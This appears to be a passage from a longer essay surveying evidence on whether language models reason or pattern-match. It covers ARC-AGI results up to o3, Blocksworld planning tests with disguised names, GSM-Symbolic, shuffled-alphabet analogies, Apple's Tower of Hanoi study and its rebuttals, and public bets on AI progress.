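By 2024 the puzzles were divided into four sets, described in *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). There were 400 easy public puzzles for training and 400 harder public ones for evaluation. Another 100 were semi-private, meaning that the organizers didn't publish them but gave them to companies' models to score the models' answers. The last 100 were private and were given only to programs running without internet access.

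Two people who attempted the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. When researchers at New York University gave each public evaluation puzzle to ten crowd workers, 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them, which is a much easier standard to meet than one person solving 99%.

### From 0% to 55.5%

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program tried combinations of operations from a hand-written library, such as grid transformations, until it found some that turned the example inputs into their outputs. This brute-force search solved about 20% of the private puzzles. No entry based on deep learning got above 1%. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles when researchers prompted it directly with the puzzles as text.

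These results supported Chollet's view that a model trained to continue text has trouble with tasks unlike its training data. But Chollet and colleagues later pooled the 2020 entries and found that together they had solved 49% of the private puzzles using some form of brute-force search, although no single entry had solved more than about 20%. They concluded that a large fraction of the puzzles were of little use for measuring progress toward general intelligence.

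Scores then rose slowly, and by early 2024 the best program had reached 33%. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, scored 5% on the semi-private set. In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started ARC Prize, a contest that offered $600,000 to the first team to score 85% with a program it was willing to publish. Around the same time, Chollet said on a podcast that even children could do the puzzles but language models could not.

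Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded within days. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes his method. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, each an attempt at the hidden rule. His software ran every program on the puzzle's examples, selected the most promising failures, showed GPT-4o their output and asked it to correct them. The software then chose an answer by a vote among the programs that got all the examples right. The method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, and the correction step accounted for 13 of those percentage points. ARC Prize measured 43% on the semi-private set.

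Greenblatt thought this refuted Chollet's claim that language models don't learn anything while answering. Several thousand random Python programs would almost never include one that solved a given puzzle, but GPT-4o's programs often did, so he reasoned that the model must have used the examples to work out roughly what the rule was. He granted that it learned much less well than people, who don't need thousands of guesses.

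GPT-4o didn't do this alone. Greenblatt spent six days writing example answers and better descriptions of the grids, and ordinary software checked the programs. Kambhampati recommends a similar arrangement. The result therefore suggests that GPT-4o could help solve unfamiliar puzzles, but not that it could solve most of them unaided.

Most of the other high scores of 2024 came from test-time training, which further adjusts a language model's parameters for each puzzle. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) describe their method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. For a puzzle with three examples, their program hides the output of one, has the model predict it from the other two, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct output more likely. It repeats this for the other examples. It also rotates the grids, flips them and swaps their colors to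 make more practice problems, up to 250 per puzzle. The model then answers several rotated or flipped versions of the real question, and the program selects the most frequent answers. The program restores the original parameters before starting the next puzzle.

This raised a small model's score on 80 puzzles from 5% to 29%. Without the rotated and recolored practice problems, the model solved fewer than half as many puzzles. A larger model scored 53% on the full public evaluation set. Combined with a program-writing system, it scored 61.9%, which Akyürek and colleagues describe as about the average human score.

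Chollet saw the method's success as support for his theory, because models did far better once they could change in response to a new problem. But the same teams also relied on large amounts of training data, which in his theory can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. Akyürek's group first trained its models on artificially generated puzzles similar to ARC's, and other researchers published a collection of 400,000. Chollet had tried to design puzzles that nobody could produce in bulk. ARC Prize treats a gap of more than ten points between the public and semi-private scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system is too closely adapted to the puzzles its developers could see. The final version from Akyürek's group scored 62.8% on the public puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 15.3 points.

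These are the main scores before o3, as Chollet and colleagues report them. Direct prompting means the model got the puzzle as text and answered it without special software.

| System | Method | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Direct prompting | Public evaluation | 0% |
| 2020 contest winner | Brute-force search | Private | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Direct prompting | Semi-private | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct prompting | Semi-private | 14% |
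| o1-preview | Direct prompting | Semi-private | 18% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Programs written by GPT-4o | Semi-private | 43% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Test-time training and program writing | Semi-private | 47.5% |
| the ARChitects, 2024 prize winners | Test-time training | Private | 53.5% |
| Jeremy Berman | Evolutionary search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Semi-private | 53.6% |
| MindsAI | Test-time training | Private | 55.5% |

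MindsAI had the highest score in the 2024 contest but declined to publish its program, so the first prize went to the ARChitects. Nobody won the $600,000 grand prize. Chollet's group wrote that the test having gone unbeaten was strong evidence that a solution did not yet exist, and estimated that Greenblatt's approach would need to generate about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%.

### OpenAI's o3

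OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. When ARC Prize tested it on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, it took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o, and did only about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize argued in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that such models had gone from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, and would still struggle with problems that required a new kind of reasoning.

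On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize had tested it with six attempts at each puzzle and with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much compute. In both settings, o3 combined its attempts before submitting an answer, without being told whether any of them was right. The scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the last column is its token totals divided by the number of puzzles.

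| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million |
| 400 public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 280,000 |
| 400 public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million |

Chollet, who wrote the analysis, called the result a genuine breakthrough and said people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. He didn't consider o3 AGI, because it still failed at some very easy tasks. With 1,024 attempts, o3 missed 34 of the 400 public puzzles, some of them straightforward for people. It didn't win the grand prize, because OpenAI had not published the model and the contest allowed far less compute.

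o3's score of 75.7% took first place on a separate public leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000 for the semi-private and public puzzles together. Whether o3 stayed within the limit depends on the price per token, which OpenAI hadn't yet set. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted the original estimate of $6,677 for the public puzzles, or about $17 each. That works out to $60 per million tokens, and at this price the two six-attempt runs together cost about $8,700, which is under the limit. ARC Prize later changed its assumption to $80 per million, the price of the later model o3-pro, which would bring the total to about $11,600 and put it over the limit. At the later price, each semi-private puzzle cost $26 with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024, compared with the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

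OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. The rules allowed this, and none of these puzzles was in the sets that o3 had to solve. But ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training for comparison.

The o3 released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but answers to easier puzzles tended to come back first, so ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard. OpenAI said that the released o3 was a different model, had less compute, had not trained directly on the ARC puzzles and had been adapted for chat. Any of these changes could have lowered the score. Later models did better, and *PotARCin*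 (2026) describes the original test as nearly saturated.

### How o3 solved the puzzles

Chollet's explanation follows from his theory. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs. A prompt retrieves one of them, but the model can't combine several into a new program for a new task, as in his view o3 could. He suggested that o3 searched through many chains of reasoning, each like a program written in English, and that a second model judged which ones looked promising. He called this speculation in ARC Prize's analysis. His main evidence was that o3 used tens of millions of tokens on a single puzzle, as one would expect if it was exploring many paths and backtracking.

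Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, offered a simpler account in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024). He thought o3 was a single language model trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to good answers. In his account, the model wrote out one line of reasoning per attempt, and the most common final answer was chosen. Tens of millions of tokens divided among 1,024 attempts comes to about 55,000 each, which one model can write in one go, so the total doesn't imply a search. Lambert added that OpenAI employees had described o3 this way, and that a new design was unlikely because o3 appeared only three months after o1. Guillermo Barbadillo, who came second in the 2024 contest, also wrote in his notes, *03 State of the art*, that o3 very likely used reinforcement learning alone.

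The token counts fit Lambert's view better. On the semi-private puzzles, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt whether it made six attempts or 1,024. On the public puzzles, attempts were shorter in the larger run, at about 23,000 tokens compared with 46,000 in the smaller one. So o3 used the extra compute to make more attempts, not longer ones. A program that searched through one branching set of ideas would probably have used it to search deeper. A second model could still have picked the best attempt, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 chose its answer.

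What the result refuted depends on how o3 worked. If it depended on a search added to the language model, Chollet could say that he had been right about language models and that OpenAI had supplied what they lacked. If Lambert is right, a language model could learn to solve most of these puzzles through further training, and the limit Chollet saw in 2024 came from how companies had trained their models up to then. ARC Prize wrote in September that o1 was still fitting a curve to its training data, and in December that the o series had fixed this problem. If o3 was the same kind of model as o1 on a larger scale, as Lambert's account implies, it would be hard to defend both verdicts.

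Another explanation for o3's score is that OpenAI used a lot of compute and special training. Compute certainly helped, but o3 already scored 75.7% with six attempts, and 172 times as much compute added only 12 points. With six attempts, o3 wrote about 280,000 tokens for each public puzzle. Greenblatt's 8,000 programs would have reached that total at just 35 tokens each, and GPT-4o also wrote out its reasoning before each program. So GPT-4o probably wrote more text than o3, but it solved only 50% of its sample, compared with 82.8% for o3. The comparison is rough, because o3 may be a larger model that uses more compute per token. Similarly, in the 2024 contests, entrants to the public leaderboard could use about 1,000 times as much compute as those competing for the main prizes, but the best scores in the two were almost the same.

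The effect of training on ARC puzzles is harder to isolate. The released o3 was not directly trained on them and used less compute, but it scored 53%, more than ten times GPT-4o's result. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore probably didn't depend on OpenAI's preparation for this test, although the released model had probably seen some of the public puzzles, which were widely available online. It is unknown how much of the gap between 53% and 75.7% came from the special training.

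ARC Prize reported that a combination of many low-compute contest entries could by then score 81% on the private set. This makes a score near 85% less impressive than it had seemed in 2019, though, unlike o3, those entries were built only for ARC.

Part of o3's advantage may have come from perceiving the grids better rather than reasoning better. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, a blog post by anokas, sorted the puzzles by the number of cells in their examples. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and badly on large ones, while grid size made little difference to people. A language model receives a grid as a long string of digits, so two cells that touch vertically can be dozens of tokens apart. Greenblatt had found a related problem with pictures of the grids, where GPT-4o couldn't read the colors correctly if the grid was larger than 12 by 12.

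anokas tested this on o1-mini, a small reasoning model, by doubling every row and column of puzzles it could solve. The rule stayed essentially the same and a person would hardly notice a difference, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the 39 enlarged puzzles. Most ARC puzzles are of a size that o3 could handle and earlier models could not. If so, GPT-4o's 5% understated how well it could work out an unfamiliar rule, and the jump to o3 overstated how much better models had become at it. The same problem probably explains some of o3's remaining errors. In several of them it clearly had the right idea but left out a row or drew a grid of the wrong size.

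## Planning problems, altered questions and long puzzles, 2022 to 2026

Chollet tried to rule out memorization by inventing puzzles that nobody had seen. Other skeptics tested for pattern matching by changing the names, numbers or length of familiar problems while keeping the logic the same.

### Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld

Kambhampati's group introduced a set of planning tests in *PlanBench* (2022). The main one uses Blocksworld, a classic problem in AI research in which a hand has to rearrange blocks on a table. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top of it.

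Suppose the blue block is on the orange one, the red and yellow blocks are on the table, and the goal is to have orange on top of blue. This takes four actions. In Mystery Blocksworld the problem is the same, but the names of the actions and objects have changed:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Feast object b from object c |
| Put down blue | Succumb object b |
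| Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| Stack orange on blue | Overcome object c from object b |

The prompt explains the rules in the new vocabulary. For example, "Attack" requires "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony", which stand for a block with nothing on it, a block on the table and an empty hand. A solver who ignores what the words normally mean has everything needed to find the plan.

The early models did badly even with the ordinary names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that neither GPT-3 nor BLOOM, an openly available model of similar size, solved any of its five-block Blocksworld problems. The paper gives a preliminary human baseline of 70% for finding the best possible plan.

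GPT-4 was better at Blocksworld but not at the disguised version. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. On the disguised version, it solved 4.3% when the prompt included a worked example and 0.16% when it didn't. The best ordinary language model scored 62.6% on Blocksworld, and none reached 5% on the disguised version.

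People would probably find the mystery version harder too, since a stack of blocks is easier to picture than an object that craves another object. But when Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a dictionary that translated every mystery term back into blocks, its score rose only to 10%. GPT-4 could translate text well and solve a third of the ordinary problems, so a system able to combine the two skills should have done much better. This is good evidence that GPT-4's success at Blocksworld depended on familiar wording.

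OpenAI's o1-preview did much better than earlier models, solving 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the mystery ones without a worked example. Because the mystery names had been public for some time, the group also replaced them with random strings such as "j4gv801gnu2it0yj". o1-preview solved 37.3% of this version, on which earlier models had scored zero. Part of the drop from 52.8% may be because the mystery problems were in its training data, but long random strings are also harder to copy and keep apart. On a second kind of planning problem, described in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview scored 94% with ordinary names and 52% with disguised ones.

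The group then tested o1-preview on 110 longer problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and it solved 23.6%. When given problems that had no solution, it recognized only 27% as unsolvable and produced a full plan for 54%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each, whichever names were used. On this evidence, o1-preview could plan without familiar words, but not reliably.

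Later models did far better on much harder problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks based on eight kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The conventional planners used for comparison each had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

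| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard conventional planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes when the names became random, so its performance still depended on wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. Despite the random names, its written reasoning regularly identified the underlying problem in four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld, but never in the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognized and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost more on the kinds it didn't recognize.

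These results refute the claim that language models can't plan without help, at least for problems where any valid plan will do. They also weaken the pattern-matching claim for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because skeptics had chosen the altered names as the test. Conventional planners remain much cheaper to run and are still well ahead at finding the shortest plan.

The form of the prompt can still produce misleading scores. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) reports perfect or nearly perfect Blocksworld scores for GPT 6 Sol when the prompt asks it to keep track of the blocks, but zeros on several measures when the prompt gives one worked example. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, has the same figures for the second prompt to two decimal places. It is more likely that the scoring software couldn't parse their answers than that the two models failed at planning in identical ways.

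### School problems with a useless detail

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, into templates. A program filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. The method of solution stayed the same, so a model that understood the original should have done equally well on the new versions. Most models did somewhat worse, though the strongest lost very little.

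Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%, and by 17.5% even for o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. Some models subtracted five and answered 185. The Apple team argued that the models were turning statements into operations, such as subtraction here, without understanding them.

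Alternatively, the models may have interpreted the question differently. School problems rarely include an irrelevant number, so a reader may reasonably suspect that the small kiwis aren't supposed to count. Pupils make this mistake too, and only a comparison with people on the same questions could show whether the models were unusually easy to mislead.

The extra length of the question is a less likely explanation. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) found that adding harmless filler to problems of this type changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The models seem to go wrong because the clause suggests a calculation. That fits the pattern-matching claim, but the models may also be assuming that a test question contains only the information needed to solve it.

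### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Hofstadter popularized letter-string puzzles as a test of analogy. In one, `abc` changes to `abd`, and the solver has to change `ijk` in the same way. Most people answer `ijl`, because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve these and other analogies without training on the task, and that it matched or beat people in most settings.

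Critics suspected that GPT-3 depended on having seen the alphabet many times. *Response* (2023) describes versions with larger gaps between letters, so that a letter might have to move two places instead of one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet itself, which kept the rule the same but made the familiar sequence useless. For example, if the prompt gives an alphabet that begins `f q b m t k r` and `fqb` changes to `fqm`, then `mtk` should change to `mtr`, because `r` follows `k` in this alphabet.

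People did about as well with the shuffled alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse, according to the summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), so the shuffling hadn't made the puzzles much harder for someone who understood the idea. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the invented alphabets at all and tried alphabets made of symbols.

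Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered puzzles also tested counting. To find the letter after `k` in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to locate `k` in a list and count forward, and language models of the time were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did.

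The code could find a position in a list, but GPT-4 still had to work out what to look for. The reply is therefore good evidence against the claim that GPT-4 couldn't recognize the analogy, but weaker evidence against the claim that its unaided ability was fragile, since people needed no such help. The reply also doesn't support the original conclusion about GPT-3, which couldn't run code.

### Apple's four puzzles

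In June 2025, a team at Apple that included four people who had worked on GSM-Symbolic published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper tested how reasoning models handle longer puzzles, using four puzzles whose rules stay the same as they grow.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
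| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river without leaving any actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The team mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, comparing them with versions that didn't write out their reasoning. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked the full list of moves, and a single illegal move meant failure.

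The ordinary versions of the models matched or beat the reasoning versions on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but almost never with eight (255 moves). The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

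Two other findings seemed to count against the models. When Shojaee and colleagues put a complete method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, but it usually went wrong around the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. The researchers suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills.

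### Output limits, impossible crossings and code

Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by the model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross, but the Apple team had tested larger groups and counted every answer for them as a failure.

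He also argued that the models were running into limits on the length of their answers. In one replication, a model stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that would print the 15-disk solution, instead of the full list of 32,767 moves, most answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens. He acknowledged that he had run too few trials for a precise result.

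The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and in Apple's revised paper Shojaee and colleagues drop the crossings with six or more pairs. The objection about length is much weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the 64,000-token limit ruled out 13 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came after about 40 moves. These lists contained illegal moves, whereas shortening an answer to save space would leave the list unfinished.

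The Apple team also rejected the use of code, because programs for Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online and a model can reproduce one from memory. The team compared this to a student using software in an exam meant to test integration by hand. This is a reasonable objection to treating the program as proof of reasoning, but it also makes the original failure harder to interpret. If the models had memorized the method, then lacking a method doesn't explain their trouble with eight disks.

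A replication supported each side on a different puzzle. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and let it solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving back and forth without progress.

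On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini did well when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four and had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for its smallest puzzles. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Claude's early failures on this puzzle therefore didn't reflect a limit shared by all reasoning models, and the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty.

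### How small errors add up

A model can know exactly how to solve Tower of Hanoi and still fail if it occasionally makes a slip. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, and slips are independent and never corrected, the chance of a perfect run of *t* moves is *p*ᵗ. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so the chance of success drops quickly:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
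|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that chooses each move with 99.9% accuracy would solve more than a third of 10-disk puzzles but almost no 12-disk puzzles. On a chart, its scores would look like a sudden collapse, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

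This calculation shows that a sharp fall need not mean a failure to reason, but a constant error rate doesn't explain Apple's results. If Claude solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, a cautious reading of "near-perfect", the same error rate per move would have let it solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles. It solved almost none, so its error rate must have been higher in the longer puzzles.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found one way this can happen. They removed the need to plan by giving models a list of words with a number for each, then telling them which words to look up and add to a running total. Models that got the first step right almost every time soon lost track. Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized model answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals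 into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Because models are trained to continue text, they may follow a record full of errors with more errors.

Reasoning models didn't show this effect, so it can't be the whole explanation for Claude. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose another. When a language model produces a token, it has to give the right weight to each of the earlier ones. They suppose that these weights are slightly off, that the resulting errors build up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, *r* for the amount of noise and *q* for the number of ways an answer can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, the chance of getting a task of length *c* entirely right simplifies to

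1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

Here is an example with *r* = 0.0001, next to a constant error rate chosen to give the same result at 100 moves:

| Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

With accumulating noise, the model stays almost perfect for longer and then gets worse faster, which is closer to Apple's results. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks using about 200,000 prompts. For Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the disks at random so that a memorized list of moves would be useless, and told the models exactly how to find each move. Accuracy still collapsed on long runs, and the formula fitted the results well. But a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so the fit alone doesn't establish that noise was the cause.

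Some of the evidence also supports a modest version of the skeptics' claim, that a model which knows a general rule may not use it every time. In Apple's tests, Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before the 50th move with 12, although the same method works for both. Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model was switching between methods as the numbers got longer. When they required it to use one method, its errors followed the formula again.

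### Whether the collapse shows a failure to reason

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They again found that accuracy dropped sharply once puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. They argue that a system that really reasons should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop is a sign of pattern matching. But they also include the calculation *p*ᵗ and note that it leads to a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi, so the shape of the curve can't show which explanation is right.

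Apple's experiment with the supplied method is more informative, because giving the models a method should have helped if they had failed for lack of one. It didn't help, so they probably had trouble carrying the method out. Sinha and colleagues conclude that people have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues count the ability to follow a procedure step by step as part of reasoning, and Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps that reaches the goal. By that definition, one careless slip in a thousand moves is a failure to reason, for a person as well as for a model. The Apple study didn't give the puzzles to people, so it can't show how often people would slip.

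Models can also complete more steps without a mistake than they used to. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, the next best. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, one of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. The tasks differ from Apple's, but these results suggest that a collapse after a few hundred moves is not a permanent limit on language models.

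Models can solve much longer puzzles with the help of outside software. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system used a small model to generate one move per call and passed the new position to the next call. For each move, it collected answers until one led every other by a fixed number of votes. It also discarded badly formatted answers, which were more likely to be wrong.

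Voting works because a wrong answer rarely wins when mistakes are independent. If each answer is right 99% of the time and there is only one plausible wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing all the moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The result shows that even a small model could nearly always choose the right next move when it had only one to choose, but not that it could have solved the puzzle alone, because the software divided the puzzle up.

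## Bets that reached their deadline or were conceded, 2022 to 2025

Critics of Apple's puzzle study objected to the impossible river crossings and the output limits only after seeing the results, and the two sides never agreed on what would count as a failure to reason. People who bet have to settle such questions beforehand. In 2022 and 2023, several people who doubted that AI would improve quickly bet money that it wouldn't. One lost, two conceded early, and one has said he will probably lose. The boldest prediction on the other side, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, also failed, but the man who made it never accepted the bets he was offered.

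### Alexander and Vitor on image generation

In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander wrote about his bet with a reader known as Vitor. In mid-2022, image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw nearly any object, but they often mixed up which object had which feature when a prompt mentioned several. Alexander thought somewhat better models would fix this, and Vitor doubted it. A skeptical commenter argued that pictures are a harder test than text. A reader can fill in what a vague sentence leaves out, but a picture of someone holding a key has to show the key in the hand.

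The bettors agreed to give five prompts to the best image generator available on June 1, 2025, with ten tries at each. Each prompt described several objects and how they were related, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

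Under these terms, a generator could pass even if it usually got such a scene wrong. One that drew a scene correctly one time in five would have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries.

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, three months into the bet. He judged that pictures from Imagen, a Google model, met three of the prompts. But Imagen's operators didn't let it draw people, so the prompts asked for robots instead. Readers objected to this change and to mistakes in the pictures. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, had its raters examine the pictures, and they agreed with the objectors. Alexander withdrew his claim and let the bet continue.

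In 2025 Alexander tried again with the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Gwern ruled that he had won. This refuted the claim that image generators would still be unable to draw such scenes in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence for his broader argument that larger models of the same kind overcome their predecessors' mistakes. DALL-E 2 produced pictures by gradually removing noise from a random image, while GPT-4o generates them piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. The bet allowed any design, so the improvement could have come from size, the new method, or both.

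### Caplan and Barnett on economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, likes to bet against claims he finds exaggerated. He told the Guardian that he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due (*This economist won every bet he made on the future*, 2023).

Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. In January 2023 Caplan tested this by giving ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver too little, and he thought enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria.

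Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the D. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he points out that ten years earlier the best systems could barely understand English, so a D was amazing progress. He challenged Caplan to a bet of $500 on these terms:

- By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each.
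- Caplan will grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if at least five of the six get an A or A-minus.
- If Barnett suspects a flawed exam or unfair grading, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace the exam with an older one.

OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. Caplan gave its answers to the same midterm 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett, who isn't an economist, separately tested GPT-4 on the exam and gave it 66, also an A.

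Caplan first thought that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his blog post, which included the model answers. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but he also tested GPT-4 on an exam from a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. This is good evidence against memorization, because neither the questions nor the answers had been online.

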